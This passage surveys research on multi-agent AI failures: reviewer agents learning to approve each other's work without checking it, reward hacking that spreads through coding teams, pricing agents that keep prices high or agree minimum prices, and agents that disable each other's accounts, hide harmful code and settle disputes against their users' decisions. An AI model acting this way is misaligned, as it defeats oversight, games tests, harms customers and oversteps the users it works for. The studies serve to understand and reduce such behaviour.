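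The researchers also trained the agents without the scorer, so the reviewers judged each solution directly and earned rewards for agreeing with one another. The average reward climbed from about 0.8 to the maximum of 1 as the agents learned to approve everything, and the trained models did worse on average than the untrained one. With the full method, the average reward stayed near 0.5, and the 3-billion-parameter models improved by 0.7 to 2.2 points on seven tests when answering alone. This comparison is good evidence that a badly designed reward for interaction can produce mutual approval.

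Opposing interests did not make the judgements very accurate, however. After 30 training steps, only 50.1% of the answers that the rewards marked as right were correct. The models' overall accuracy on validation questions was 45.8%, so a good score was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

Scoring the verifier against known results helps, but the solver can still make verification too easy. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write and verify solutions, and scores both tasks this way. The paper describes an "empty solution loop" that can arise if the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions. The solver may start producing empty answers, and the verifier earns a high reward for correctly rejecting them while the task goes unsolved.

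Peer prediction rewards an agent for how well its answer helps predict its peers' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses this to train models without a stronger judge. The method's guarantees cover an agent that deceives alone, but not a group that colludes.

### Agents that stop checking

Agents can also drift into approving each other's work without any training. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game of ten episodes. In each episode, two agents do separate tasks and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving its partner's complete work log. The logs are too long to fit in the agents' short messages, so the rules always require the agents to reject.

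The game's reward works against this rule because it gives 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work. If the partner is right with probability *p*, blindly accepting its work earns 10*p* points on average, and blindly rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). When partners are right 87% of the time, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

Agents at first followed the rule. After they learned from the game that their rejections were wrong, many wrote private notes that relaxed the rule, and then began to accept. In pairs of untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents, both accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes. Among ten released models, this rate ranged from 14.0% for Gemma 4 31B to 85.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at the tasks but colluded in 82.0% of episodes.

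"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour, since the agents were usually right about their partner's work and often reached the same conclusion separately. The harm is that their approval is no longer evidence that anyone checked the work. The untrained Qwen agents accepted incorrect work in 10.5% of their verdicts.

Penalizing those mistakes is harder than it sounds. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting wrong work loses a further λ. Accepting blindly still pays unless

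λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when partners are right 87% of the time, and 36 when they are right 95% of the time. The error rate cancelled out in the earlier example because the reviewers could tell right work from wrong. Here they lack the evidence to do so, and blind acceptance is rewarded more often as partners get better.

Luo and colleagues based the training reward on evidence. Without the log, an agent got 0 for rejecting work and −1 for accepting it, even if the work was right. With the log, it got 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They also rewarded the agents for solving their own tasks, because task success fell in an earlier-stage comparison without this reward. The agents trained together for 192 interactions and still saw the game's misleading feedback throughout.

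Training cut the collusion rate from 65.0% to 1.0%, while task success barely moved, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In a version of the game where the log could be sent, the agents accepted 92.3% of the time once it had arrived, about as often as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. With an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent. The evidence comes from one training run and ten test sequences, but it shows that joint training can make agents stricter with each other. It helped that a program could compare text to check whether the log had arrived, since in most work it is harder to decide what counts as enough evidence.

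Without such training, the habit can outlast the reward that caused it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a similar game with three released models, saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted improperly twice, and continued it under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
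|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one agent was replaced and the reward was stopped, the remaining agent still accepted improperly in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, but the new agent never did. When the reward continued, the new agent often learned to accept improperly too. For GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh.

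The colluding agents rejected nearly all faulty work as soon as they could really check it. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, two of the models accepted it in none of 45 cases and the third accepted it in 2 of 45. The agents had apparently learned to accept a summary when nothing better was available, and had not become loyal to their partners.

The agents in *CoMAS*, *V1* and *PROVE* learned through joint training. Cahyono's agents, and those in the experiments on cheating, pricing and sabotage below, were already released models that researchers put into groups, so their behaviour cannot show whether a cooperation bonus causes collusion. As with Avalon-M1's decline in reporting, finding the cause would require a comparison model trained without the reward in question.

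### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can spread cheating without agreeing to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

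Team members could read a record of one another's code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and measured the percentage of agents that cheated:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
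|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 44% of the time without any example, probably because a sentence in the team instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

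An accepted cheat gives other agents apparent permission and a method that works. The permission matters, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The method also matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Catching a cheat does not stop others from cheating if they can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

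Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

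The cheating habit seems to last mainly within a conversation, much as Cahyono's agents lost theirs when their memory was wiped. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Other models may be less sensitive to their peers. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested seven models in 420 teams and varied a message from one teammate. Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated when the teammate was silent, 55.7% when it was honest and 66.2% when it encouraged cheating. Several models had little room to change. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and never opened the message. DeepSeek V4 Pro responded strongly, cheating at a rate of 78.3% with a silent teammate, 45.0% with an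 honest one and 98.3% with one that encouraged cheating. A message is also a weaker influence than Vaid's records, which showed agents code that worked and a label that seemed to approve it.

### Prices that stay high

Customers benefit when sellers' agents fail to cooperate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents sell similar products for 300 periods. Each agent set a price after seeing both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate.

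Under the study's demand formula, both sellers earn more when both charge high prices, but either can briefly earn even more by undercutting the other. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47, each earns 22.3 per period. If both charge 1.92, the price a single owner of both firms would choose, each earns 33.7. If one seller then cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41.2 and its rival earns 20.0. The price cut gains it 7.5 once, but if the rival responds and both fall back to the competitive price, it earns 11.4 less in every later period. An agent that expects a price cut to start a price war therefore does better by keeping its price high.

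Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 agents 21 times under each of two sets of instructions, and the agents charged more than the competitive price under both. When the instructions stressed profit, the agents earned close to what a monopolist would. When the instructions mentioned winning sales with lower prices, the agents charged less. To test whether fear of a price war played a part, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

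A company's choice of model and the way it sets up its agent can both affect whether pricing agents collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that chose a price every period from a full record, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high together. Agents that revised their strategy every 25 periods from a summary moved towards the competitive price.

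In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), explicitly telling agents not to collude lowered prices almost to cost. A regulator could not rely on such an instruction, since each seller has a reason to leave it out. Differences between the agents also weakened collusion, although a difference in model size alone did little.

Agents can fix prices more openly when they have a private channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets with three to eight sellers with identical costs, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents could communicate privately, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion, because strong competition between sellers with identical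 costs would also produce them.

### Failed teamwork, sabotage and truces

Anthropic's experiments also show that models that easily agree on prices can be bad at working together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. All the games were poor, and assigning roles or appointing a CEO made little difference.

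Some failures arose because copies of a model tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for a limited job queue sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This similarity can make agents get in one another's way when they need to divide work, but it may also help them settle on a high price without talking.

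Conflicting instructions led agents to sabotage one another. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

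Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent locked the others out and later restored their access. More capable models were not necessarily more restrained, since they could also use force sooner.

In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them, even though the decision belonged to the users.
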